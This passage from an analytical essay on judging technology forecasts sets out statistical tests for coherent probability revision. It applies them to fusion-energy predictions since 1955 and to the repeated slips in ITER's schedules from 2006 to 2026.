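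That last check uses the martingale condition. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event must be a martingale. If she expects her probability next year to average 40% across everything she might learn, it should be 40% now. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), which applies the condition to estimates of a patient's risk, notes that it holds whatever kind of model produces the estimate, although real estimates only approximate it.

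Every survey in the series has to use the same event, such as arrival "by the end of 2040." Arrival "within ten years" is a new event each year, so its probability can keep rising or falling without incoherence.

The no-drift condition is easy to misapply to overdue technologies. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives each of twenty technologies a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. By 2025 four have arrived, which puts them at 100%, and she gives the other sixteen 25% each. The average is still 40%, so there is no drift. But an analyst who looked only at the sixteen would see every probability fall by 15 points and might conclude that the forecaster had been too optimistic. People discuss fusion and AGI as overdue because, like the sixteen, they have not arrived. A fair test for drift needs a set of events chosen before anyone knew which would happen.

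The median date is not a martingale. It normally moves later as long as nothing happens, and the possibility that balances this is an arrival, which ends the revisions. Later medians alone therefore do not show bias. The mean date is a martingale when it is finite, but for the long-tail forecaster it is infinite. Even a finite mean depends on the chance of extremely late arrival, about which forecasters know least. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) describes how statisticians use the median remaining time for this reason when some of the events in their data have not happened yet.

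With enough data, an analyst can also check whether a forecaster's current probability predicts the next change. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests the reasoning of language models, fits a straight line that predicts each change in probability from the probability before it. For a coherent forecaster, the slope is zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the forecaster is becoming entrenched. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents and treats a negative slope as overreaction. Careless reporting can also produce a negative slope, because a number that was too high by accident is usually followed by a lower one.

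### Movement against uncertainty reduction

A forecaster who changes her mind a lot should, on average, end up knowing more. Augenblick and Rabin showed how to calculate this. If *p* is the probability of a fixed event, its uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The movement of a series is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

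The proof takes one line. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The martingale condition makes the expected value of *q* equal to *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

A hypothetical forecaster estimates each year the probability that a robotaxi service will open in a certain city by the end of year five. The service does not open by then.

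| Year | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.0625 | 0.2275 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.09 | 0.2275 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.405 | reduced by 0.25 |

The forecaster's estimates moved about 60% more than she should have expected. After four years of large revisions, she was hardly less uncertain than at the start, which suggests she was reacting too strongly to each year's news.

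One series like this is still very weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin proved that when a coherent person's forecast starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, there is less than a 5% chance that its movement will exceed about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true 5% threshold is close to 1.31. The forecaster in the table would need about fifteen 30-point swings to reach even 1.31.

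Too little movement in a single series doesn't show that a forecaster is incoherent. Suppose another forecaster gives the service a 10% chance of opening in each of the five years. As the years pass without it, her probability that it will open by the deadline falls from 50% to 44%, 38%, 29%, 17% and finally 0%. Her movement is only 0.06, yet she is coherent. If the service had opened in year five, the jump from 17% to 100% would have brought her movement to 0.72. Averaged over all possible outcomes, her movement is exactly 0.25. A coherent forecaster might therefore produce a long, smooth decline in the probability of an overdue technology.

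With many series, an analyst can test whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when total movement is at least 3, which would usually take about a dozen completed forecasts that began at 50%. The reports need not be evenly spaced, so surveys that skipped some years can be used. Random noise in the reported numbers always adds movement, but modest noise adds little. In one simulation, reports that mostly stayed within five percentage points of the person's real view raised movement by about 2%.

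The movement test is good at detecting forecasters who overreact to news but poor at detecting those who were too optimistic from the start. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, with 100 series from forecasters who overreacted, it detected the error 62% of the time, compared with 3% for a simple test of average drift. When forecasters handled news correctly but started at 60% where 50% was right, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate, while the drift test detected it 52% of the time. The drift test is therefore better for checking whether a field's dates are always too early, and the movement test is better for checking whether forecasters overreact to news.

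### Pooling forecasters and events

Both tests need far more data than one technology can supply. Augenblick and Rabin used 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, and the tendency was strong among those who forecast often. The excess movement therefore seems to be at least partly a trait of the person, which could not have been seen from a single event.

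When Augenblick and Rabin calculated statistical error, they allowed for correlation among those 593,218 probabilities, both within each event and within each person. Forecasters read the same news, so their beliefs about an event move together, and one person's habits affect all her forecasts. An analyst of arrival forecasts has to make the same allowance, and will usually find much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

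Suppose ten car companies each gave itself an 80% chance of launching a robotaxi by a certain year, and all ten missed. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of this would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million, and the companies' estimates would be indefensible. Now suppose all ten needed the same regulator's approval, and there was a 15% chance that it would refuse everyone. Each company could still have had an 80% chance of launching, but the probability that all ten would miss would be about 15%, so ten misses would not be surprising.

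Even partial dependence between forecasts removes most of the evidence that extra forecasts would add. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation *r*, the average of *n* forecasts is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty forecasts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just over three. More fusion experts who all depend on the same machine therefore add almost no evidence. Forecasts of unrelated technologies help much more, though the analyst then has to assume that people make the same kind of error about all of them.

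Recording the cause of each delay before counting missed dates helps avoid counting the same cause several times. If one late magnet supplier held up four fusion projects, the four missed dates are roughly one piece of evidence about how fusion companies set dates. The companies may deserve criticism if each should have foreseen that the supplier could be late, but that would still count as one shared oversight.

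### Scoring forecasts before the event has happened

Coherence tests do not show who was closest to the truth. That requires scoring the forecasts, which is difficult for fusion or AGI because neither has an arrival date to score them against. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains why it is a mistake to score only the forecasts whose events have happened, and gives a method that avoids the problem.

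The method is provisional scoring. The analyst picks a cut-off date and treats any later forecast or arrival as if it fell on that date. For medians, the score is then the gap in years between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The formula halves the gap, which does not affect the ranking. Here are two invented forecasters who gave medians for three technologies in 2016 and are scored in 2026.

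| Technology | Arrived | Early forecaster | Her error | Late forecaster | His error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 2020 | 1 | 2024 | 3 |
| B | Not by 2026 | 2022 | 4 | 2035 | 0 |
| C | Not by 2026 | 2023 | 3 | 2040 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | | 3 |

On technology A alone, the early forecaster does better, with an error of one year against the other forecaster's three. With all three technologies included, she does worse, by eight years to three, because she had expected B and C to arrive years ago. Leaving out unresolved cases favours people who forecast early dates, since events that come early are more likely to have happened already. At worst, it rewards a forecaster for claiming that everything is certain to arrive before the cut-off, because nobody will count the cases where it doesn't.

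Taggart and colleagues demonstrated the bias from scoring only events that have already happened, using a simulation of 10,000 products that would all eventually fail. One forecaster had all the available information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed, and scoring only those gave the second forecaster the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315. When the simulation scored every product, with a cut-off at six months, the first forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275.

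The scores are provisional because the ranking can change with the cut-off. If technology B arrives in 2028 and C in 2029, the final errors will be 13 years for the early forecaster and 21 for the late one, which will put the early forecaster ahead after all. The 2026 score was still correct for the years it covered, when she had been too hopeful. The analyst must choose the cut-off without regard to the results, because scoring everyone just after a famous arrival favours the optimists.

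Mean dates can't be scored this way, because two forecasters can give the same probability of arrival for every year up to the cut-off and still have different means. The method does work for forecasts that allow for "never". But it can't distinguish between medians beyond the cut-off. In 2026, medians of 2035 and 2090 get the same score for a technology that has not arrived.

We can tell forecasters apart sooner if they give probabilities for each year. The penalty for each year up to the cut-off is the squared difference between the forecast probability of arrival by then and the outcome, which is 1 if the technology had arrived and 0 if it had not. The sum of these penalties is a yearly version of the score that Taggart and colleagues recommend for full probability curves. If a technology has not arrived after three years, a forecaster who gave 10%, 20% and 30% for those years has a total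 penalty of 0.14, and one who gave 30%, 50% and 65% has a total of 0.76. If it had arrived in the second year, the totals would have been 1.14 and 0.46, and the bolder forecaster would have done better.

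## What researchers have said about fusion's distance since the 1980s

Physicists have been publishing dates for fusion power since 1955. Few attached probabilities, so most of these forecasts can be tested only by the rate at which the dates slipped.

### Dates from the 1950s to the 1970s

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. In his opening address he predicted that within two decades someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", according to a commemorative brochure from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2008). TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) took him to mean useful electric power by 1975 and reported that he considered the date conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project.

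If Bhabha meant electricity from fusion, his forecast failed in 1975. At its fusion conference, the IAEA (2008) argued that he had been right "in some sense", because by 1975 tokamaks had confined a hot plasma that gave off neutrons. That reading is generous, because Bhabha also said the discovery would solve the world's energy problem for good, and no plasma of the 1970s came near to doing that.

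According to a story in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, someone at the next conference, in 1958, asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." If the story is true, his date had moved only from 1975 to 1976, a slip rate of about a third.

At the same conference the British physicist John Cockcroft gave a more careful forecast in his closing summary, which the IAEA brochure also quotes. He agreed with a colleague, Peter Thonemann, that reaching breakeven might well take ten years, and said it would take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. His first forecast put breakeven at about 1968, but the National Ignition Facility (NIF) passed it in December 2022, about 54 years later. His second forecast gave only a minimum wait and has not failed. The American physicist Edward Teller expected a longer wait than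 Cockcroft did.

By 1971 experiments in Moscow and California had held hot plasmas for much longer than before, and confidence had returned. In *Fusion*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Post (1971) expected the first applications in the 1980s and the economic benefits "in full swing by 1990". This depended, he said, on growing budgets and five good years of plasma physics, and he described his predictions as those of an optimist. A year later Lev Artsimovich, a leader of the Soviet programme, said that fusion would be ready when society needed it, which set no date that could be missed (quoted in Fumento, 2017, *State of the Union*).

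### "Always 30 years away"

The best-known statement about fusion's distance is the joke that it is 30 years away and always will be. The earliest printed example in Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from *BusinessWeek* in 1990. The physicist Robert Park told the magazine that people had been saying this, and added, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." The joke's form is older and comes from a quip about Brazil as the country of the future.

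The joke that fusion is always a certain number of years away has appeared with different numbers. Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion* printed it with 20 years in 1996. In November 2014, New Statesman's *Forever 20 years away* used 20 and the BBC used 30. A Gizmodo journalist writing *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* in May 2026 could not find the joke's origin, though one researcher recalled a version from the 1960s that used 50.

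The joke that fusion is always the same number of years away describes a slip rate of exactly 1, meaning that the forecast arrival date moves back one year every year. Such a slip rate can be coherent, but it may not describe what researchers expected.

### The review of 45 publications

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke against the literature. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for terms such as "fusion energy" combined with phrases such as "years away", and followed references from one source to the next. After screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they kept 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022. They gave priority to journal articles but also accepted technical reports, government documents, conference papers and editorials.

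For each publication, they recorded how many years away it placed fusion, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They separated the first demonstration plant from the first commercial plant, judging from context when the text was unclear. Some publications gave more than one number, so their table has 23 values for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial plants.

They then fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. On the curves, the distance grew and then shrank, peaking at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant and at 53.0 years in 2001 for a commercial plant. In their conclusion, they quote the demonstration curve, which puts fusion 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now. They declare the old joke wrong, "technically speaking", and say that progress is accelerating.

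The four distances match the curve if "now" is 2022, the last year of their data. They can then be turned into dates.

| Year of the statements | Fitted distance (years) | Implied date | Slip since the row above (years) | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 | 0 |

Between 1992 and 2022, the estimated time to fusion power fell by a year and a half, while the implied arrival date moved more than 28 years later, a slip rate of 0.95 years per calendar year. Figures meant to refute the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away therefore nearly confirm it. The case for progress has to rest on the last decade, when the implied date did not move.

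### How far the data bear this out

The straight lines are more encouraging, with the distance to a demonstration plant falling by 0.25 years per year and the distance to a commercial plant by 0.43. (One sentence of the review swaps these two slopes, but the next sentence and the table give them correctly.) Takeda and colleagues present both as progress, and in a sense they are, but the demonstration date still slipped by 0.75 years per year and the commercial date by 0.57. If the demonstration line continued, the distance would reach zero in about 2105.

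Neither line is statistically distinguishable from no change in distance. If there were no trend, samples of this size would still show one at least this strong 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% of the time for commercial plants. For demonstration plants, these figures give a 95% range of slip rates from about 0.35 to 1.15, which includes the joke's value of 1.

The curves fit much better than the lines. They account for 34% of the variation in the demonstration values and 45% in the commercial ones, compared with 7% and 8% for the lines, and the corresponding chances are 1.7% and 0.4%. This is evidence that the distance changed over time, which is a weaker claim than that fusion is getting nearer. Claims of acceleration also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The curve for demonstration plants is a parabola, which must fall faster every year once it turns down. Extended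 forwards, it reaches zero in about 2031, nine years before the arrival date implied by its value for 2022. Extended backwards, it puts fusion zero years away in about 1981.

The early part of that parabola depends on a single quotation. The table's only demonstration value from before 2000 comes from a 1989 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that its author was recalling an older belief. A 1992 careers guide in Popik's collection put a successful demonstration 25 to 40 years away, well beyond the fitted 19.3. Starting from the middle of that range would reduce the slip rate for the thirty years from 0.95 to about 0.5.

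About a dozen of the other values come from publications that repeat the joke, or something very like it, rather than make a forecast. One is a 2018 book chapter that Takeda co-wrote. He and his colleagues kept these values because they thought an author who chooses to quote "30 years away" instead of "50 years away" probably shares the sentiment. That may be true of some authors, but one publication quotes the saying to dispel it and is still counted as a forecast of 50 years.

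Refitting the straight lines without the doubtful entries shows how much those entries affect the lines. The second and fourth rows below are calculated from the review's table and do not appear in the review.

| Values used | Change in distance per year | Chance of so strong a trend if there were none | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, all 23 | −0.25 | 21% | 0.75 |
| Demonstration, without the 1989 quotation | −0.57 | 2% | 0.43 |
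| Commercial, all 26 | −0.43 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Commercial, without 11 versions of the joke | −0.60 | 23% | 0.40 |

Both corrections favour Takeda and colleagues. Without the 1989 quotation, the fall in the distance to a demonstration plant since 2000 is steeper and no longer looks like chance. The implied date still moves later, from about 2032 for statements made in 2000 to about 2041 for those made in 2022. But any advantage in fit that the parabola has over a straight line could now be due to chance, so the 19-year slip of the 1990s largely disappears. The evidence for an early loss of confidence is stronger for commercial plants, because several publications from 1986 to 1991 gave about 30 years and most of those from the following two decades gave about 50.

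Even the better figures deserve caution. Eight of the quotations say "at least" or "at the earliest", and the review treats these lower limits as estimates. It counts one mention of "the 2030s" as 2040 and another as 2030. One of the demonstration values is for a sustained fusion reaction in 2035, which would not supply electricity to a grid. The entries are also not independent. A book by McCracken and Stott said in 2005 that a power plant could be supplying the grid "within 30 years", and the 2012 edition repeats this, which makes the implied date seven years later. Such repeats make the trend look more certain than it is.

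Takeda and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say that the subject was too vague for them to design a systematic review, that they may have missed publications, and that remarks about fusion's distance often reflect opinion and bias more than scientific assessment. They still consider the sample good enough to show the general trend. They suggest that the optimism came from successful experiments in the late 1990s and from the public projects and private companies that became prominent around 2010, but they concede that their data can't show whether the companies caused the optimism or benefited from it.

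Takeda repeated the result to Gizmodo in May 2026, saying that fusion was 28.3 years away twenty years ago and that scientists now believe it is only 17.8 years away. This account omits the 1992 estimate of 19.3 years, so the distance seems only to have shrunk. The 17.8-year estimate also dates from 2022, which puts fusion's arrival in about 2040. Counting from 2026 instead moves the date back four years, to about 2044. If the 2040 date still held, fusion would be about 14 years away.

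Takeda, who co-founded the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering, worries more about excessive hope than about the joke. In his recent poll of 4,000 members of the Japanese public, 27% said fusion would first generate electricity "within 10 years", the most common answer. He thinks society may expect fusion before the industry is ready to supply it.

### A distance that grows with the programme

Turchi (2022), a physicist with sixty years in the field, recalls that the promised wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research programmes. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, he writes that the wait grew from 10 years to 20, then to 30, and might now exceed 50 for a commercially viable plant. In his words, "the only time scale is the elapsed time". This is the narrow form of the Lindy effect, and it implies a slip rate of 2.

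Turchi was writing from memory, but his rule can be checked against dated forecasts. Post wrote that fusion research had begun about twenty years before 1971, and he expected its benefits to be in full swing 19 years later, which fits the rule. The rule also fits 2001, when the programme was about 50 years old and the review's commercial curve stood at 53 years. It fails after that, because the programme was about 70 years old by 2022, yet none of the review's commercial values from 2018 onwards is above 30. Cockcroft's forecast doesn't fit either, since he allowed at least twenty years when the work was less than ten years old.

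Turchi's explanation is that people rely on enthusiasm while a technology is too immature for facts to be available. He doesn't think this is peculiar to fusion. Engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, also putting it 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use the technology. Its developers could build, test and rebuild quickly, which gave them a time scale other than the years already spent. Fusion machines may be too big and expensive for that, though Turchi, who is affiliated with Compact Fusion Systems, sees some hope in start-ups with smaller and cheaper designs.

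### One physicist's odds

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), a blog post by an anonymous plasma physicist, gives probabilities, which show the author's confidence in a way that a number of years can't: 80% that "we will get fusion" before 2035 and 90% before 2040. The author defines success as a steady experiment with Q above 5, a pulsed one with Q above 5 that fires at least once a second, or the sale of fusion power to a grid. The author's figures were 50% and 70% before private companies made the international ITER project less crucial. Raising the 2035 figure from 50% to 80% is justified only if the rise of these companies was about four times as likely if fusion was coming by then as if it was not.

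The post also gave Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC a 30% chance of success by 2025 and 70% by 2030, and Helion's machines 5% and 20% for the same dates. Neither succeeded by 2025, and SPARC has yet to start up. In May 2026 Tammy Ma, who directs the fusion technology institute at NIF's parent laboratory, told Gizmodo that no other facility had come close to NIF's energy gain. NIF doesn't qualify either, because it fires one to three times a day.

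Removing the years that have passed, and ignoring all other news, changes the author's odds as follows.

| Forecast | Odds in 2022 | Odds after 2025 passed without success |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC by 2030 | 70% | 57% |
| Helion by 2030 | 20% | 16% |
| Any project before 2035 | 80% | At most 71% |
| Any project before 2040 | 90% | At most 86% |

The last two rows are upper limits because the chance that some project would succeed by 2025 was at least SPARC's 30%.

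These two failures are weak evidence about the author's judgement. If the two projects were independent, the author's forecasts implied a 67% chance that both would miss 2025, so the outcome favours a sceptic who was certain of it by a factor of only 1.5. The author also made a factual error on the optimistic side, writing that laser fusion had crossed Q = 1 "a few months ago", when NIF reached that point only in December 2022. The author may have meant the gain that counts only the energy absorbed by the fuel.

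Readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten objected that the projects face the same difficulties and could easily fail together, whereas the author had written that their failures were unlikely to be all correlated. The objection is sound, but the author's 80% already allows for a lot of shared failure. If the seven projects with odds for 2035 or earlier were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding by 2035 would be more than 98%. The 80% is only ten points above the figure for SPARC alone by 2030, so the case for a lower estimate depends mainly on SPARC.

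One of those readers, who worked on fusion under a grant, thought most of the project odds were about ten times too high, with exceptions for SPARC and ITER. He gave a 20% chance of fusion energy on the grid by 2035 and 35% by 2040. A person could coherently hold both these forecasts and the 80% and 90% ones, because an experiment can pass Q = 5 many years before any plant sells electricity. Another reader quoted Daniel Jassby, formerly of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who thought practical fusion electricity was unlikely within half a century.

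Specialists writing at about the same time disagreed by decades, far more than the roughly 11 years that the review's demonstration curve moved between 1992 and 2022. They still disagree. Ma told Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing whether it took "a decade or five". In the same article, Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the fusion company Terra Fusion, thought it likely that within ten years a machine would produce more energy than all its equipment consumed.

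## How fusion projects and companies reset their schedules

Fusion projects leave a clearer record of dates than physicists' remarks do, because projects need schedules to hire staff, order parts and request funding. These dates are targets, so a single miss is weak evidence of what anyone believed. A long series of dates is more useful, because one organisation keeps setting them for the same machine and outsiders can compare them with progress on site.

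### ITER's schedules from 2006 to 2024

ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, formally began in 2006 with a plan to start the machine in 2016, according to Scientific American's *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. In late 2008 the project announced a two-year delay. The ITER Council, which oversees the work for the member governments, adopted the later date in June 2009, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Adopts New Schedule* (2009). A year later the Council accepted a further delay, to November 2019, and a cost estimate that had roughly doubled to €15 billion, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010).

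A timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* also lists a move of the target date to 2020. In June 2016 the Council chose December 2025, according to ITER (2016). The next full schedule, called Baseline 2024, came eight years later, and ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives its dates.

| Schedule | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Stated reason or basis |
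|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | about 2021 | Original ten-year plan |
| June 2009 | late 2018 | mid-2026 | Two-year slip, with operation in phases |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | 2027 | Construction delays |
| about 2012 | 2020 | – | A further delay |
| June 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | New review of suppliers' dates and progress on site |
| June 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | Pandemic, faulty parts and over-optimistic planning |

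In both 2006 and 2024, ITER was scheduled to start ten years later. The date had moved 18 years in 18 years, a slip rate of 1, which matches the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. The rate was about 1.0 between 2010 and 2016 and about 1.1 between 2016 and 2024, so no single bad revision explains the delay. Changing the starting point also makes little difference. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* treats 2018 as the original date, and a series that starts with the June 2009 schedule also has a slip rate of about 1.

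The deuterium-tritium experiments, which are the purpose of the machine, have also slipped by about 18 years. According to Scientific American, they were originally planned for about five years after the start, or around 2021.

ITER planned its 2016 schedule more carefully than earlier ones but still missed the new date by years. According to ITER's *First plasma* (2016), hundreds of engineers, technicians and schedulers spent nearly 18 months reconciling information from manufacturers in over twenty countries with progress on site.

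### How the choice of milestone changes the size of the delay

Over ITER's whole schedule history, its start of operation and its deuterium-tritium experiments have slipped at the same rate. In the 2024 revision alone, the rates differ greatly because ITER replaced the first plasma milestone with a "start of research operation".

| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline | Years moved | Slip rate |
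|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 2025 (first plasma) | 2034 (research operation) | 9 | 1.1 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Deuterium-deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 | 0.5 |

The delay is nine years, four years, three years or nothing, depending on which row is used. Journalists mostly used the start of operation, as in The Chemical Engineer's *ITER postponed by a decade in €5bn overhaul*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) gives eight years because it puts the new first plasma at 2033 or later. ITER's own summary states the three- and four-year delays outright, but readers have to work out the nine-year delay from the dates 2025 and 2034.

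ITER argues that its old and new start dates mark different events. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test with hydrogen at 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of the machine's full current. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general since October 2022, called it "rather symbolic", according to Physics World. Full current would have followed in 2033, after four more stages of assembly and operation. Under Baseline 2024, before the machine starts, workers will install the blocks that shield the vessel and the divertor, which absorbs intense heat from the plasma. ITER then plans 27 months of research with hydrogen and deuterium.

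He has a point, but first plasma had become so modest partly because of how ITER limited the delay in 2016. *ITER governing council pushes schedule back five years and trims budget* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that the Council expected to save money by postponing parts that the initial start-up did not need. In 2024, ITER said it had no choice because those parts would not have been ready. Either way, the 2016 plan called for starting an incomplete machine, while the 2024 plan starts later with the missing parts installed. Comparing start dates therefore understates the 2016 delay and overstates the 2024 one.

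The deuterium-tritium dates avoid most of this problem because that milestone has kept its meaning. They slipped about eight years between the 2010 and 2016 schedules, a slip rate of about 1.3 years of delay per year elapsed, and four years between the 2016 and 2024 schedules, a rate of 0.5. On this measure ITER's planning has improved, though the project has yet to show that it can meet the new date.

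ITER's internal estimates suggest a rough breakdown of the nine years. In June 2022 the project expected first plasma about 35 months late, in November 2028. In 2023 its head of communications, Laban Coblentz, told Scientific American that defective parts had caused another delay of roughly two years, which he expected to overlap with the first. Depending on the overlap, first plasma as originally planned would have come between late 2028 and late 2030, three to five years late. The other four to six years reflect the more complete machine and any delays that ITER found later.

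The same problem could return in 2034 if ITER starts with less equipment than now planned. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* describes plans for a first research phase with a temporary tungsten wall and 40 megawatts of microwave heating, twice the original amount. If ITER switches on in 2034 with half of that heating and no divertor, it will have met the date only by reaching an easier milestone. A forecaster who wants to score the 2034 date should record the planned equipment now.

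### The gap between knowing of a delay and publishing it

In its 2024 summary, ITER claims it had made clear since October 2020, "publicly and to our stakeholders", that it could no longer achieve first plasma in 2025. Its public statements at the time were less clear. On 19 November 2020 the ITER Council announced that it had identified some effects on the 2025 date that "still remain to be assessed", and it kept the 2016 schedule (ITER, 2020). At least one outlet, Research Professional News, took this as reassurance and titled its article *Experimental fusion reactor could still fire up in 2025 as planned*. In mid-2021 ITER was still talking about measures "to prevent any delays", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

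On 17 September 2021, Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, told journalists that first plasma in 2025 was "no longer technically achievable", according to a Euractiv report reposted in Slashdot's *ITER Nuclear Fusion Reactor Hit By COVID Delay, Rising Costs*. He still expected ITER to reach full fusion power by 2035.

Outsiders learned the size of the expected delay only when the journalist Charles Seife sued for documents under the US Freedom of Information Act. He reported in Scientific American that ITER's internal estimates put the delay at about 17 months as of November 2021 and about 35 months as of June 2022. Those delays would move first plasma to about May 2027 and then November 2028. ITER's website still listed December 2025 as the date for first plasma in early July 2022.

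That month ITER said that "it made no sense to set a new baseline" without all the information (World Nuclear News, *ITER fusion project preparing to outline revised timetable*, 2022). Bigot had died in May, and the Council wanted his successor to "own" the new date. ITER expected to publish a schedule in April 2023 but then postponed the revision, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline*. The Council received the proposal in June 2024, and its members endorsed the overall approach that November (ITER, 2024).

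By ITER's own account, its official date was out of reach for three years and eight months before a new one appeared. Measured from Bigot's press conference, the gap was two years and nine months. Throughout that time, the official date was useless as a forecast. Anyone who took it as the project's current view would have calculated a slip rate of zero from 2016 until 2024, then a jump of nine years.

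The internal estimate had slipped by 18 months in the seven months to June 2022, a slip rate of about 2.6 months per month. One revision over such a short period is weak evidence, but the new estimate also omitted known problems. For example, the French nuclear regulator had stopped assembly in January 2022, partly because it was not convinced the radiation shielding was adequate.

ITER had reasons to wait, since member governments plan budgets and deliveries around the baseline, and a schedule that changed every six months would be hard to use. But the project could have kept its baseline and published a current estimate beside it. When Seife asked for the June 2022 estimate, Coblentz refused and said it was no longer accurate.

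In early 2022, an outsider could have improved on the official date of December 2025 with figures that ITER did publish. Bigot said that the project had completed nearly 0.7% of its work each month for five years, but only 0.35% a month in 2020. By the end of 2021, ITER had done 75.8% of the work needed for first plasma, according to its *Corporate Highlights*. The remaining 24.2% would have taken until late 2024 at the earlier pace, or until autumn 2027 at the 2020 pace, which falls between the two internal estimates. This calculation is crude, because the last quarter of a project may go more slowly than the average.

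There were also warnings before the pandemic. In February 2017 Bigot told US officials that "the progress is on schedule". ITER then expected a large magnet coil to be ready to ship within the month and a section of the vessel by the end of the year. According to Scientific American, manufacturers finished them in January and April 2020. The start of assembly moved from 2018 to 2020, but first plasma stayed in 2025, so workers would have to finish the rest about two years faster than planned.

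A forecaster should ask why when an early milestone slips and the final date does not. There may be a good reason, such as spare time in the original plan. An ITER spokesman told World Nuclear News in 2022 that the project's 2025 date included no contingency, and that a contingency of 50% to 75% might be the European or US norm for such a project. Adding that much to the nine and a half years between June 2016 and December 2025 gives a range from late 2030 to early 2033.

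The Council's 2016 wording, "challenging but technically achievable", describes what ITER could do if almost everything went well. That gives the earliest plausible date, and a forecaster's median should have been years later. The same mistake recurred in 2021, when Bigot gave up the 2025 date for first plasma but kept 2035 for full fusion power. According to *Corporate Highlights*, a group within the project was looking for ways to keep the 2035 date. In 2024 ITER moved deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

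By September 2021 at the latest, forecasters should have given first plasma in 2025 almost no chance. Baseline 2024 therefore added new information only about how long the delay would be.

### ITER's dates in 2025 and 2026

ITER has not announced another change of dates since 2024. In November 2025 the Council said that the project was "somewhat ahead of schedule" and spending less than planned (ITER, 2025). It cited the schedule performance index, the ratio of work done to work planned by that time, which had stayed above 1.0 for two years. According to Barabaschi's paper, ITER did 30% more work in 2024 than in any earlier year. In June 2026 the Council was still judging the project against Baseline 2024 (ITER, 2026).

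The vessel's assembly offers a more direct check on ITER's schedule. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER placed the sixth of the nine modules that form its ring-shaped core in July 2026, almost six months early. Assembly began in April 2025, so the modules have gone in about three months apart. At that pace, the ninth would follow in about May 2027, which agrees with ITER's date of mid-2027. Earlier in 2026, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported that ITER aimed to finish this step by the end of that year. If so, the project is behind a more ambitious plan but ahead of its official one.

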